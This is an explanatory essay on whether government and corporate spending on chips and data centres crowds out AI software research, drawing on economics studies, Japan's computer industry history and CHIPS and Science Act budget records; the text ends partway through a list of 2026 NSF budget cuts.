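# Whether hardware and manufacturing priorities crowd out software innovation in the race for AI leadership

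## The claim, the reply, and what crowding out means

Whether hardware spending crowds out software innovation is a question about how countries seeking to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) divide money, skilled people and political attention. Hardware means chip factories, data centres and their power supply. Software means the methods and code that turn this hardware into useful AI systems. Governments subsidise the hardware, and companies are building it on a scale with few peacetime precedents. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) with Teddy Tawil, puts the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US economic output.

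Some critics argue that a hardware build-out of this size takes money, engineers and attention away from research on algorithms. Others reply that this research depends on computing power, so hardware spending helps software advance.

### From chip factory to trained model

A modern AI model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running text, images or other data through the program in batches and adjusting the parameters slightly after each one to improve the program's predictions. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that ordinary processors are too slow. Firms such as Nvidia design chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once. A factory, most often one of TSMC's in Taiwan, etches the design onto silicon with machines from a handful of suppliers. Other firms add memory and wire the chips into servers. A data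 centre houses thousands of these servers, cools them, links them with fast cables and powers them. An AI laboratory trains its model in a data centre it owns or rents, and similar machines then run the trained model to answer users' questions.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report from a research firm that follows China closely, describes a longer chain with eight layers: raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models, communication networks, connected devices such as drones and robots, and applications. Five or six of these are hardware, depending on whether cloud infrastructure is counted.

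Software innovation happens in four areas: model design, training methods, data, and the code that runs the chips. In a "mixture-of-experts" design, only some of the parameters process a given fragment of text, which saves arithmetic while the model keeps the capacity of a much larger one. Training methods determine how the program adjusts the model's parameters, the order in which it processes data, and what counts as a good answer. People must collect, clean or generate the data; one technique, distillation, trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the code that runs the chips, engineers can store a model's numbers in a coarser format (quantization), so that the same chip holds and processes more of them, at some risk to quality. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gives Chinese examples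 of nearly all of these.

*Compute* is computing power for AI, measured either as a total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, FLOP) or as the operations per second that the available chips can perform. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. If a laboratory halves the arithmetic needed to train a model, the effect for that model is the same as doubling its data centre. *Industrial policy* is government action to build up chosen industries through grants, tax credits, loans, procurement or trade rules.

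### The argument and its three conditions

Crowding out happens when spending on one activity reduces another because both need the same scarce resource. For hardware to crowd out software in AI, three things must all be true:

1. Hardware and software need the same scarce resource.
2. The hardware programme takes that resource from software work that would have happened.
3. Software loses more than the added hardware gives back.

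The first condition holds more clearly for some resources than for others. An engineer who works on the chemistry of silicon wafers cannot easily switch to designing AI training methods. Money is easier to redirect than people. Electricity and memory chips are also scarce, but data centres mostly compete with each other for them. Political attention is the hardest resource to measure, but ministers have limited time, and a factory is easier to show to the public than an algorithm.

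The second condition is that the money or people used for hardware would otherwise have gone to software research, which nobody can observe. If a government pays for a chip factory by borrowing, or by cancelling a motorway, software research may lose nothing. A large hardware budget beside a small software budget is therefore weak evidence of crowding out, since the software budget might have been just as small without the factory.

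Even if the first two conditions hold, the third must hold too, and it is where AI hardware differs from most other things a government might subsidise. A new data centre may help the same researchers who lost a colleague to its construction, so one has to compare the loss with the return. A fighter jet, by contrast, does nothing for the computer firm that lost an engineer to it.

The reply to the crowding-out argument is mainly an objection to this third condition. According to the reply, compute is the *binding* constraint on AI progress, meaning that more compute would raise output and more of anything else would not. If six bakers share one oven and are already waiting to use it, the bakery can make more bread by adding a second oven but not by hiring a seventh baker. If AI research is similar, researchers are waiting for computing time, and some of them could move to hardware work without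 slowing software progress.

This is a strong claim, and its defenders sometimes need only a weaker version, in which researchers and compute both matter but compute is worth more at the margin. How much this weaker version supports their case depends on how easily researchers can replace compute, which economists have tried to estimate for frontier AI companies.

What limits computing capacity also differs by place. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors built a financial model of data centres and concluded that "time to power", or how quickly a site gets electricity and starts running, matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. They estimate that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over 5 percent of its total value. Rhodium Group likewise calls energy supply and transmission the core binding constraint on data centres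 outside China. Inside China, the shortage is of advanced chips. So "compute is the bottleneck" can refer to a shortage of grid connections in Virginia or of chips in Hangzhou, and a grant to a chip factory does little to relieve the grid shortage.

### Who holds which view

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make the clearest case for building hardware. Their reasons are geopolitical as much as technical. They expect the countries that host the data centres to shape who controls AI, what values it carries and how people use it. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, a lead they regard as fragile. In their model, though, a subsidy has to be very large to change where companies build, because computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and its price is much the same everywhere.

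Chan agrees that compute matters but denies that it is everything. He told the committee that if compute alone decided the contest, the United States would hold the decisive advantage. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI capital projects in 2025, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese players, planned $53 billion over three years. Yet Chinese laboratories trail closely, which he attributes partly to algorithms and engineering they adopted because chips were short. Critics of hardware spending could take this as evidence that scarcity encourages software innovation, while defenders could reply that the laboratories were coping with a handicap. Rhodium Group notes that China's leading model builders have repeatedly named constrained access to compute as a core limit on their ability to compete.

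Chan's own list of American gaps includes compute for university and other non-commercial researchers, who lack the machines that companies have. He partly agrees with the reply, since he wants more basic research and thinks it is short of hardware.

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closer to the critics. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he wrote in late 2025 that the United States was betting hundreds of billions of dollars on compute and ever-larger language models, and asked whether it was racing toward the wrong finish line. China, he wrote, was putting smaller AI systems to work in factories, by choice or necessity. Froman is questioning aims, though, and neither he nor the other writers here argue that data centres take people or money away from software research. Doubts about priorities are common in the policy debate, but the mechanism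 needed to turn them into a crowding-out argument has to come from economics.

Mark Rosenblatt, a technology investor, made the opposite complaint, that America favours software and neglects manufacturing, in RealClearPolicy's *We’re Losing the AI Product Race. Here’s How to Win It* in October 2025. He argued that China delivers AI in products such as drones, medical kiosks and robots, while America delivers "software and safety". He blamed three decades of tax and trade rules that rewarded moving production abroad, and wanted Congress to set up an institution to backstop more than $600 billion of private lending for factories, equipment and training. He also pointed out that Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, contained no direct incentives for domestic manufacturing.

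Rosenblatt and the critics of hardware spending draw the line between hardware and software in different places. He lists running cloud infrastructure among the things America already does well, alongside writing code and training models. So he puts data centres on the software side, and the hardware he sees as neglected is robots and the factories that make them. Someone worried about algorithms would count data centres as hardware. Much of the disagreement over whether America spends "too much on hardware" goes away once each party says which hardware it means.

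Rhodium Group objects to the whole framing, arguing that policymakers have fixated on chips, cloud and models, the layers where the United States is strong, and overlooked raw materials, energy, networks and devices. If attention is the scarce resource, this view implies that most layers have lost out and that AI models are among those that have gained.

### The economics of a fixed supply of engineers

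Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, put the mechanism of crowding out in one line of arithmetic. Treat scientists and engineers as the only input to research and development (R&D). Then

spending = number of engineers × average pay.

A subsidy raises spending on engineers, but it may not raise the number of engineers, because higher pay can absorb the whole increase. A single firm with a grant can hire more engineers, but if the country has a fixed number of them, all firms together cannot.

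An example with invented numbers shows what this does to firms without a grant. A country has 10,000 engineers who earn $100,000 each. The chip and software industries each have a payroll budget of $500 million, so each employs 5,000 engineers. The government then gives chip firms another $1 billion to spend on engineers, which doubles total demand from $1 billion to $2 billion. In this example, the engineers can do either job and the software industry's budget does not change.

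| Supply of engineers | Pay | All engineers | At chip firms | At software firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | $100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fixed | $200,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Grows in proportion to pay | about $141,000 | about 14,100 | about 10,600 | about 3,500 |
| Grows freely at the old pay | $100,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

With a fixed supply, pay doubles. The chip firms have three times the money but only 50 percent more engineers, and the software firms lose half their staff even though their budgets don't shrink. In the third row, pay and the total number of engineers each rise by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2, since the two factors must multiply to 2), and software firms lose just under 30 percent of their engineers. In the last row, they lose none.

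The table covers the first two conditions. For the third, suppose that better chips make every remaining software engineer more productive. With a fixed supply of engineers, each would have to become twice as productive for the software side to break even. In the third row, each would have to become 1.41 times as productive. The required gain is smaller when the supply of engineers grows faster.

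Which row is realistic depends on how much time one allows and on who may enter the country. Romer found that American universities awarded no more bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 than in 1981. Noncitizens responded much more strongly than citizens. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of noncitizens earning a US doctorate in natural science or engineering each year doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number of citizens rose from about 8,000 to about 10,000. These figures are old, but the supply of researchers still depends partly on visas.

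### What happened when governments spent more on research

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American pay. He compared the wages of scientific personnel from 1968 to 1994, taken from the Current Population Survey of US households, with federal R&D spending, which rose and fell with the defence budget. Most R&D money goes on salaries, and the supply of researchers responds little to pay, so a significant part of each increase in government spending went into higher wages. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal R&D spending rose by 11 percent relative to the size of the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised the pay of physicists by 6.2 percent and of aeronautical engineers by 5 percent.

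Goolsbee concluded that judging R&D policy by dollars spent overstates its effect by an estimated 30 to 50 percent, because some of those dollars buy no additional research. He also concluded that public money directly crowds out private invention, because firms without government contracts must pay the higher wages too. His example, quoted in Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), was a computer manufacturer without federal funding whose electrical engineers became more expensive.

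Postrel also reports that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such rise. This bears on the first condition because crowding out was largely limited to the skills that the subsidised work used. A chip programme is therefore likely to hurt AI software only to the extent that both need the same kinds of people.

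A quarter of a century later, a larger study, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025), pointed the other way. It examined whether government-funded R&D displaces private R&D or attracts it, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing or prop up ones in decline. Defence R&D, however, depends mostly on threats and wars. The study therefore used predicted changes in it as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in government funding that is unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects.

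Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-financed R&D led, on average, to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm, an effect they call "crowding in". Their analysis of wages and employment suggests that firms hired more researchers and did not just pay existing ones more. The additional private research raised productivity, and the government funding also increased private R&D in the same industry in other countries.

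The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wages and employment can rise together, as in the third row of the table. The studies also measure different effects. In Goolsbee's study, the firms that lose are those without a grant that compete for the same people. Moretti and colleagues measure private research in the industry or firm that receives the money, so their comparison leaves out losses in other industries that engineers leave to work there. This gap is important for AI because a finding that subsidies for semiconductor research draw more private money into semiconductors would not show how nearby software companies were affected.

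The effects of research funding also depend on the time horizon. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines the significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five US federal agencies and finds that more non-defence funding led to more innovative activity and, in the long run, higher business productivity. Because training an engineer takes years, a programme could raise wages at first and still add to research a decade later. That research would come too late if the next three years decide the AI race.

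All of these studies concern research budgets, in which people are the main cost, whereas AI hardware is mostly buildings, machines and chips. Romer partly anticipated this difficulty. He wrote that if other research inputs, such as computers, are easy to get, a subsidy can increase their use even when the number of scientists is fixed, but that it would then be cheaper to subsidise the equipment directly. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending in the decade he looked at. In AI its share is far larger, and advanced chips are hard to get. A subsidy for buying chips can therefore push up the price of a fixed supply, as Goolsbee found with engineers.

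### Leadership in what?

The third condition compares the losses to software with the benefits hardware brings in return, which requires a common measure. Countries that say they want to lead in AI may have any of three goals in mind.

One goal is to have the best models. The competitors are frontier laboratories, the companies that train AI models at or near the best available performance. Chan judged in April 2026 that China's top models lagged the American ones by several months or more. A hardware programme helps with this goal only if it soon gives those laboratories more compute. A chip factory that opens in five years and makes chips for cars gives them almost nothing, so even a modest loss of researchers could outweigh the benefit.

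Another is adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use a country's AI. China's target is 70 percent penetration of AI agents, applications and devices across its economy by 2027, although Rhodium Group finds such targets vague and hard to measure. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, largely because they are free to download and cheap to run. Software that makes models small and efficient helps adoption. Adoption also requires a different kind of hardware, such as factory robots for AI to control. Froman reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000.

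The last is control of the supply chain, so that no rival can cut off the chips, minerals or machines. No single country has this today. American dominance in advanced chips depends on manufacturers and sole suppliers in Asia and Europe, and Rhodium Group regards China as the only nation with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers. A government with this goal wants the factories themselves. It might accept a real loss of software talent in exchange for security, so the crowding-out argument could be correct about the loss without giving that government a reason to change course.

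## Japan's computer industry: strong hardware, weak software

Japan is the historical case that best fits the claim that prioritizing hardware crowds out software innovation. In the 1970s and 1980s, its companies, with government help, became some of the world's leading makers of chips and computers. In the 1990s, as software came to matter more in almost every electronic product, they lost ground to American rivals that many people had expected to decline. How well this history supports worries about today's chip subsidies depends on whether Japan's focus on hardware drew money and engineers away from software.

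### Government projects in chips and in software

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran Japan's industrial policy. According to *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989), MITI's joint hardware projects began in the early 1960s and improved Japanese firms' skills in processor design and other areas. In the late 1970s MITI brought several firms together to develop very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips that hold a great many transistors. The leading computer makers, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, concentrated on mainframes, large central computers whose market IBM dominated.

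MITI also paid for software, but got little in return. Cusumano describes nine joint software projects that began between 1966 and 1985, with budgets totaling about 78 billion yen, some of it from companies. The first, the Japan Software Company, received a subsidy of 2 billion yen and had 200 engineers working to create a common language for incompatible computers. They failed, partly because Hitachi and Fujitsu had meanwhile decided to make IBM-compatible machines. In the 1970s a MITI agency allocated 10 billion yen to ready-made programs and acquired 70 of them, but Japanese customers preferred tailored software and often expected the computer maker to supply it free. Another project spent 7.5 billion yen on an automated "software factory". Its engineers wrote tools for PL/I, an unpopular programming language, and for processing jobs in batches, just as programmers were moving to interactive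 terminals.

MITI kept financing software projects while it supported chips, which suggests that chips did not take software's share of the public budget. Cusumano blames the software projects' poor results on bad planning, disagreements over objectives and technology that changed faster than the plans. Cancelling the chip programme would probably not have fixed any of these problems. A Cato Institute article on Japanese technology policy described the government's total spending on promoting technology as strikingly low. Companies' own priorities probably mattered more than MITI's.

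### The Fifth Generation computer

The Fifth Generation Computer project (1982 to 1992) was MITI's attempt to lead in AI. Its name refers to four earlier generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and VLSI chips. The fifth would also use VLSI chips, but it would have a thousand processors working at once on logical statements, while an ordinary computer of the time carried out one instruction after another.

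In this style of computing, known as logic programming, a programmer supplies facts and rules and then asks a question. The facts might be that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and the rule might be that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When the programmer asks who Carl's grandparent is, the machine searches for a chain of inferences that leads to Ann. MITI's planners hoped that a fast enough machine of this kind, with a large store of knowledge, would converse in ordinary language and let people without training write programs.

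MITI had wanted about twice the eventual budget and expected companies to contribute. The companies declined, but eight sent researchers at the government's expense. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the final investment at 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Partly in response, the US Department of Defense started a $600 million computing programme planned to last five years.

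The researchers built a workstation for logic programming, linked several together to run in parallel, and extended Prolog, an existing logic language. American experts who reviewed the work up to 1987 called the hardware "world-class" and praised the software engineering. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) credited the project with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and with large gains from parallel processing. But few researchers outside the project used the workstations, and Cusumano found in 1989 that the project had made only limited progress on automatic programming.

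Critics complained that the project led to no commercial products. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the aim was always basic research for the benefit of the international community. This is a fair defence against the commercial complaint, but not against the scientific one, which is that the project left out neural networks, the family of methods from which today's AI models descend. The project had designed its hardware for a different method, and the hardware lost most of its value when the field moved away from that method.

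The Fifth Generation project is weaker evidence for crowding out than its reputation suggests. Much of its work was software research. It employed too few people to cause a national shortage of engineers, and it may have added to the supply. A New York Times article of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces, credited it with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

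### Measuring the decline with patents

The best evidence that weak software hurt Japan comes from company patents. *Going Soft* (Arora, Branstetter and Drev, 2013) followed 133 American and 77 Japanese listed companies from 1983 to 2004. Nearly all made electronics, semiconductors or information technology (IT) hardware such as computers. Including American packaged-software companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would have made Japan look worse, but the study left them out because Japan had very few listed counterparts.

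A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on, so citations give a rough measure of where an invention's ideas came from. Arora and colleagues classed an IT patent as software if its text contained the words "software" or "computer program". They then looked at how often other IT patents cited these software patents. The raw count would have risen anyway, since each year there were more software patents to cite, so they used a rate:

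citation rate = citations ÷ (number of citing patents × number of patents available to cite)

Suppose 100 hardware patents make 40 citations to a pool of 200 software patents. The citation rate is 40 ÷ (100 × 200), or 0.002. If the pool doubles to 400 and citations double to 80, the rate stays the same, and hardware has become no more dependent on software. The full model also accounts for how long ideas take to spread and go out of date.

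By this measure, an IT patent from 2003 was almost 3.2 times more likely to cite a software patent than one from 1990. Inventors in Japan took less part in this shift toward software. Their IT patents were 31 percent less likely than others to cite IT patents in general, but 63 percent less likely to cite software patents.

To see whether this hurt the companies, Arora and colleagues estimated research productivity, meaning how many patents a firm obtained from a given R&D budget:

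log(patents) = β × log(R&D spending) + sector effect + period effect + Japan effect in that period

The Japan effect is the productivity gap between a Japanese firm and an American firm with the same budget in the same sector. The paper treats these logarithmic gaps as percentages and puts Japan 70 percent ahead from 1983 to 1988 and 20 percent behind from 2000 to 2004. When the logarithms are converted exactly, Japanese firms were about twice as productive as American firms in the first period and 14 percent less productive in the second. The table shows the converted figures, with 1 meaning equal productivity.

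| Japanese patents per American patent, same R&D budget | 1983–88 | 1989–93 | 1994–99 | 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Electronics | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Semiconductors | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| IT hardware | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The estimated fall in Japan's relative productivity was larger in sectors that relied more on software. Software patents made up 4 percent of the average firm's patents in electronics, 11 percent in semiconductors and 20 percent in IT hardware. From the first period to the last, Japan's relative productivity fell by 27 percent in electronics, 48 percent in semiconductors and 64 percent in IT hardware. This is what one would expect if software was the problem, although only the fall in IT hardware is statistically clear. According to the paper, Japanese hardware makers ended up behind their American rivals,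 but its coefficients imply that they lost most of an enormous lead and were still slightly ahead.

The study's second measure, stock-market value relative to the cost of replacing a firm's assets, showed a similar pattern. In the late 1990s, investors valued American firms' accumulated R&D more highly than Japanese firms'. Once Arora and colleagues accounted for how much each firm relied on software, the difference disappeared.

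Most rival explanations do not predict that Japan's losses would be largest where software mattered most. The collapse of Japan's asset bubble at the end of the 1980s, for example, hurt the whole economy. The strong yen should have done the most damage in electronics, which sold many cheap standardised goods, yet electronics recovered some ground after 1993. The results also held when Arora and colleagues removed newer American firms of the kind venture capital financed, patents that drew on university inventions, or firms that owned an important technical standard.

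### Where the shortage of software engineers came from

Arora and colleagues suggest that Japanese companies could not find enough software engineers at home. By their count of new IT graduates and incoming foreign IT workers, the American inflow was about 68 percent larger than the Japanese one in 1995 and nearly three times as large in 2001. The gap widened mostly because of H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers temporarily. In some of these years the United States brought in more IT specialists than its IT degree programmes produced. American companies also sent far more programming work abroad than Japanese ones did.

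The United States had roughly twice Japan's population, so by these figures Japan was adding more IT workers per head in 1995 and fell behind only afterwards. Its relative research productivity was already falling by then. But the figures leave out people already in the workforce, and an IT graduate in Japan may not have learned much about software.

Japanese companies may have been weak in software because they lacked engineers, or because their managers failed to see how important software had become. Arora and colleagues tested the two explanations by looking at where companies did their research. Managers who undervalued software would presumably do so everywhere, while managers who lacked engineers at home would do their software work abroad. Software made up 6 percent of Japanese companies' patents from inventors in Japan, but 24 percent of those from inventors in the United States.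 For American companies' inventors at home, the share was about 17 percent. So Japanese companies did a lot of software research where there were people nearby who could do it.

Cole (2013), in *Academic Entrepreneurship*, doubts that the location test shows a shortage of engineers in Japan. The study used US patents for both locations, and filing in a foreign country costs more. Companies may also have sent their American laboratories the projects with the best sales prospects in the United States, and these may have contained more software. In that case the gap would exist even if Japan had plenty of engineers. Cole's objection is plausible, but he offers no data on how companies assigned projects. The location test is still decent evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show what caused it.

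Cole puts much of the blame on universities. Stanford and Berkeley established their computer science departments in 1965. The University of Tokyo had a comparable science department from 1975, but its engineering faculty had no undergraduate department of information and communication engineering until 1991. Japan's 1997 national curriculum drew heavily on an American one from 1991. After a reform in 1991, engineering schools no longer had to teach liberal arts, and universities moved lecturers they could not dismiss into information technology, one of the few fields the education ministry still allowed to grow. By 1998, about a quarter of the staff in information science departments specialised in subjects with little or no connection to computer science.

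None of this had much to do with chip subsidies, and neither did Japan's restrictive immigration rules. One part of Cole's account resembles crowding out. Japanese universities had a fixed supply of student places, and the education ministry set the numbers until 2006. After that, the whole engineering faculty at the University of Tokyo had to agree on any change, so established departments could protect their share. In May 2012 the faculty had 150 places for electrical and electronics engineering and 80 for information and communications. At Stanford, where students choose more freely, about 250 graduated in computer science that year and 50 in electrical engineering. Japan's hardware departments kept places that software could have used, but they did so because of how universities made decisions, and no hardware programme paid them to do it.

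Employers' behaviour fits the crowding-out explanation even less well. If hardware firms had been bidding for the same engineers, software engineers' pay should have risen too, as American engineers' pay did during the defence build-up that Goolsbee studied. Cole found that companies were reluctant to hire computer science graduates. Japanese software engineers earned 49 to 57 percent of what their American counterparts did, compared with 57 to 63 percent for engineers in general. These pay figures come from long after the hardware boom, so they cannot rule out an earlier bidding war, but they are more consistent with weak demand than with fierce competition.

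Many of Japan's software engineers wrote programs for one customer at a time. *Customized Software*, a study of Japanese users from the 1990s, reports that over 85 percent of the country's software spending went on customised programs. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, links this to the structure of the hardware industry. Each large computer maker supplied its own hardware and software, so independent developers had no common platform on which to sell the same program to many buyers. The hardware industry may therefore have harmed software by splitting up its market, which is a different mechanism from taking its engineers. Compatible computers would have solved this problem, but a smaller chip budget would have done little to produce them.

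Cole also points out that the United States, not Japan, is the exception. He expects Japan's software record would look better when compared with those of other rich countries. If he is right, the main thing to explain is why the United States succeeded, and Japan's chip policy cannot explain that.

### What the hardware gave back

Even if hardware drew some talent away from software in Japan, the third condition requires counting what the country gained from hardware. Its electronics companies did well in the mid-2000s from digital cameras, DVD recorders and flat-screen televisions, although these soon became commodities with thin margins. Japanese firms also stayed strong in video games, which depend heavily on software. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to Japan's tradition of comics and animation, so good hardware can't be the only reason. Nobody has compared the total gains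 with the losses in computers and chips.

The main finding of *Going Soft*, which critics of hardware spending tend to overlook, is that hardware makers got less out of their hardware research when they were weak in software. A government that wants a strong chip industry should therefore care about software engineers too. The study does not measure how hardware spending affects the output of software companies.

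In Japan's case that effect was probably small, because software research needed little hardware. In 1989 the workstations for Sigma, MITI's largest software project, sold for as little as $12,000. A better domestic chip industry did little for a programmer who already had one, and any engineer who moved from software to chips was close to a pure loss for software. AI research needs large amounts of compute, so Japan's experience is a poor guide to whether prioritizing hardware would hurt AI software on balance. It is more relevant to the supply of people, because more chips would not have given Japan's universities more computer science lecturers or its companies more visas.

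## The CHIPS and Science Act: factories funded, research promised

While Japan's government supported chips and software through separate projects, the United States put its chip subsidies and its plans for scientific research into a single law, the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. Congress funded the chip factories at once but left nearly all the research money to later yearly votes, and it has since approved far less than the law authorized. This looks like hardware crowding out science, and the budget records are detailed enough to check whether it is.

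### One law, two kinds of money

Congress normally spends money in two steps. An *authorisation* sets up a programme and states how much Congress may later spend on it. An *appropriation* lets an agency draw money from the Treasury. An agency with an authorisation of $10 billion and an appropriation of $6 billion can spend $6 billion. Most research agencies need a new appropriation each fiscal year. The budget years below are fiscal years, so 2026 means 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

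The chip half of the law appropriates $52.7 billion, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for members of Congress (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023). Of this, $39 billion is for companies that build, expand or equip chip factories in the United States, and $11 billion is for chip research. The rest goes to smaller funds for defence, training and international cooperation. Congress mainly wanted a safer supply of chips. The American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from about 36 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2020, and none of the most advanced capacity was in the country.

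Chip makers can also claim a tax credit, originally 25 percent of what they invest in factories and manufacturing equipment. It has no fixed budget and needs no yearly vote, because the Treasury forgoes whatever companies are entitled to claim. The credit may be worth more than the grants. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in the United States. If all of that qualified at 25 percent, the credit would save TSMC alone about $41 billion.

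The largest authorisations in the science half are for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research and education in every field except medicine and supplies about a quarter of federal research money at American universities. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, puts the NSF's share at $81 billion over five years. The chip half also gives the NSF $200 million to train chip workers. Unlike the authorisations, that money needed no further vote.

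| Billions of dollars | Amount in the 2022 law | President's request | Voted by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory incentives | 39.0 | – | 39.0, in 2022 |
| Chip research | 11.0 | – | 11.0, in 2022 |
| Tax credit for chip factories | 25% of investment | – | no yearly vote |
| NSF, 2023 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| NSF, 2024 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| NSF, 2025 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| NSF, 2026 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
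| NSF, 2027 | 18.9 | 4.0 | undecided |

The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $62.1 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) from 2023 to 2026, and Congress provided $36.7 billion, or 59 percent. Most of the NSF figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The latest come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group.

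Only a small part of the missing $25 billion would have gone to software. The NSF's computer science directorate had $989 million in 2024, about 11 percent of the agency's budget. The law authorized the NSF's research budget, excluding a new technology directorate, to grow by about 52 percent between 2024 and 2026. If computer science funding had grown at the same rate, the directorate would have received roughly $500 million more in 2026 than in 2024. That is a lot for university departments, but less than a thousandth of the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters that year.

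### Did the factories take the money?

Congress sets the NSF's budget separately from the funding for chip factories. It divides annual spending among a dozen bills, and the NSF shares one with NASA, the FBI and the Census Bureau. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $81.1 billion in total, including $24.9 billion for NASA, $11.5 billion for the FBI and $8.8 billion for the NSF. If the total is fixed, an extra dollar for the NSF has to come from another part of the bill. A Senate Commerce Committee summary describes the chip money as "emergency supplemental appropriations". Budget rules generally exempt emergency money from the annual limits, so cancelling the factory grants would not have raised the limit on the bill that funds the NSF.

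The argument that paying for the factories hurt science indirectly, by making Congress more worried about debt, is unconvincing because the sums are too small. The chip appropriations average about $10.5 billion a year over five years, while the federal deficit was about $1.7 trillion in 2023.

Congress has also long authorised more money for the NSF than it appropriates. Between 2002 and 2010 it passed three laws that authorised rapid growth in the agency's budget, none of them tied to a large chip-factory fund. The totals in this table include one-off supplements, such as the $3 billion the NSF received from the 2009 economic stimulus.

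| Years | Authorised for the NSF | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–07 | $37.7 billion | $27.9 billion | 74% |
| 2008–13 | $45.6 billion | $43.2 billion | 95% |
| 2023–26 | $62.1 billion | $36.7 billion | 59% |

The gap was wider after 2022 partly because the target was more ambitious, but the NSF's budget also did worse. Before adjusting for inflation, its regular appropriation grew by 22 percent from 2002 to 2007 and by 17 percent from 2007 to 2013, but shrank by 1 percent from 2022 to 2026. Something held the budget back more than usual, and the chip programme is one possible cause.

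The timing suggests that spending caps, rather than the factory funding, led to the NSF's budget cut. In December 2022, four months after funding the factories, Congress gave the NSF 12 percent more than the year before. If chips had used up the money or goodwill available for science, the NSF's budget should have suffered then. In June 2023, Congress capped annual spending for 2024 and 2025 to end a dispute over the government's borrowing limit, and the NSF's budget fell 8 percent in 2024.

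The caps explain only part of the shortfall. In 2023, before they existed, the NSF and two other research agencies received nearly $3 billion less than the law authorised, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. Biden had signed the law, but his budget request for 2024, sent to Congress before the deal on the caps, fell more than $5 billion short for the same three agencies. He and Congress seem to have treated the authorised sums as optional from the start, and the caps then removed the chance of even moderate growth.

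The votes don't reveal a trade-off either, because members of both chambers voted on chips and science together. The Senate passed the law by 64 to 33 and the House by 243 to 187. *The road ahead for the CHIPS and Science Act*, from SPIE, a society of optical engineers, notes that far fewer Republicans than Democrats supported it. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, so the coalition that had authorised the research money was no longer in charge when the 2024 budget came up. That would have been a problem for the NSF whether or not the law had also funded factories.

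Competition for political attention is harder to rule out. Congress funded the chip subsidies in August 2022, which left chip companies little reason to lobby for research funding in later votes. If Congress had let factory grants grow only when research budgets did, the companies might have lobbied for both. But the push for chip subsidies may be what got the NSF's $81 billion authorisation through Congress. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

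### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

After President Trump returned to office, the main threat to the NSF was the White House. For 2026 the administration asked for $3.9 billion, 57 percent less than the year before. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion. The details of the request make it hard to see as a trade of software for hardware:

- Computer science would have lost 65 percent, and mathematics and physical sciences 67 percent.
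- Research on microelectronics and semiconductors would have lost 54 percent.
- AI, which the NSF funds through several directorates, would have gained 3 percent and reached $655 million.

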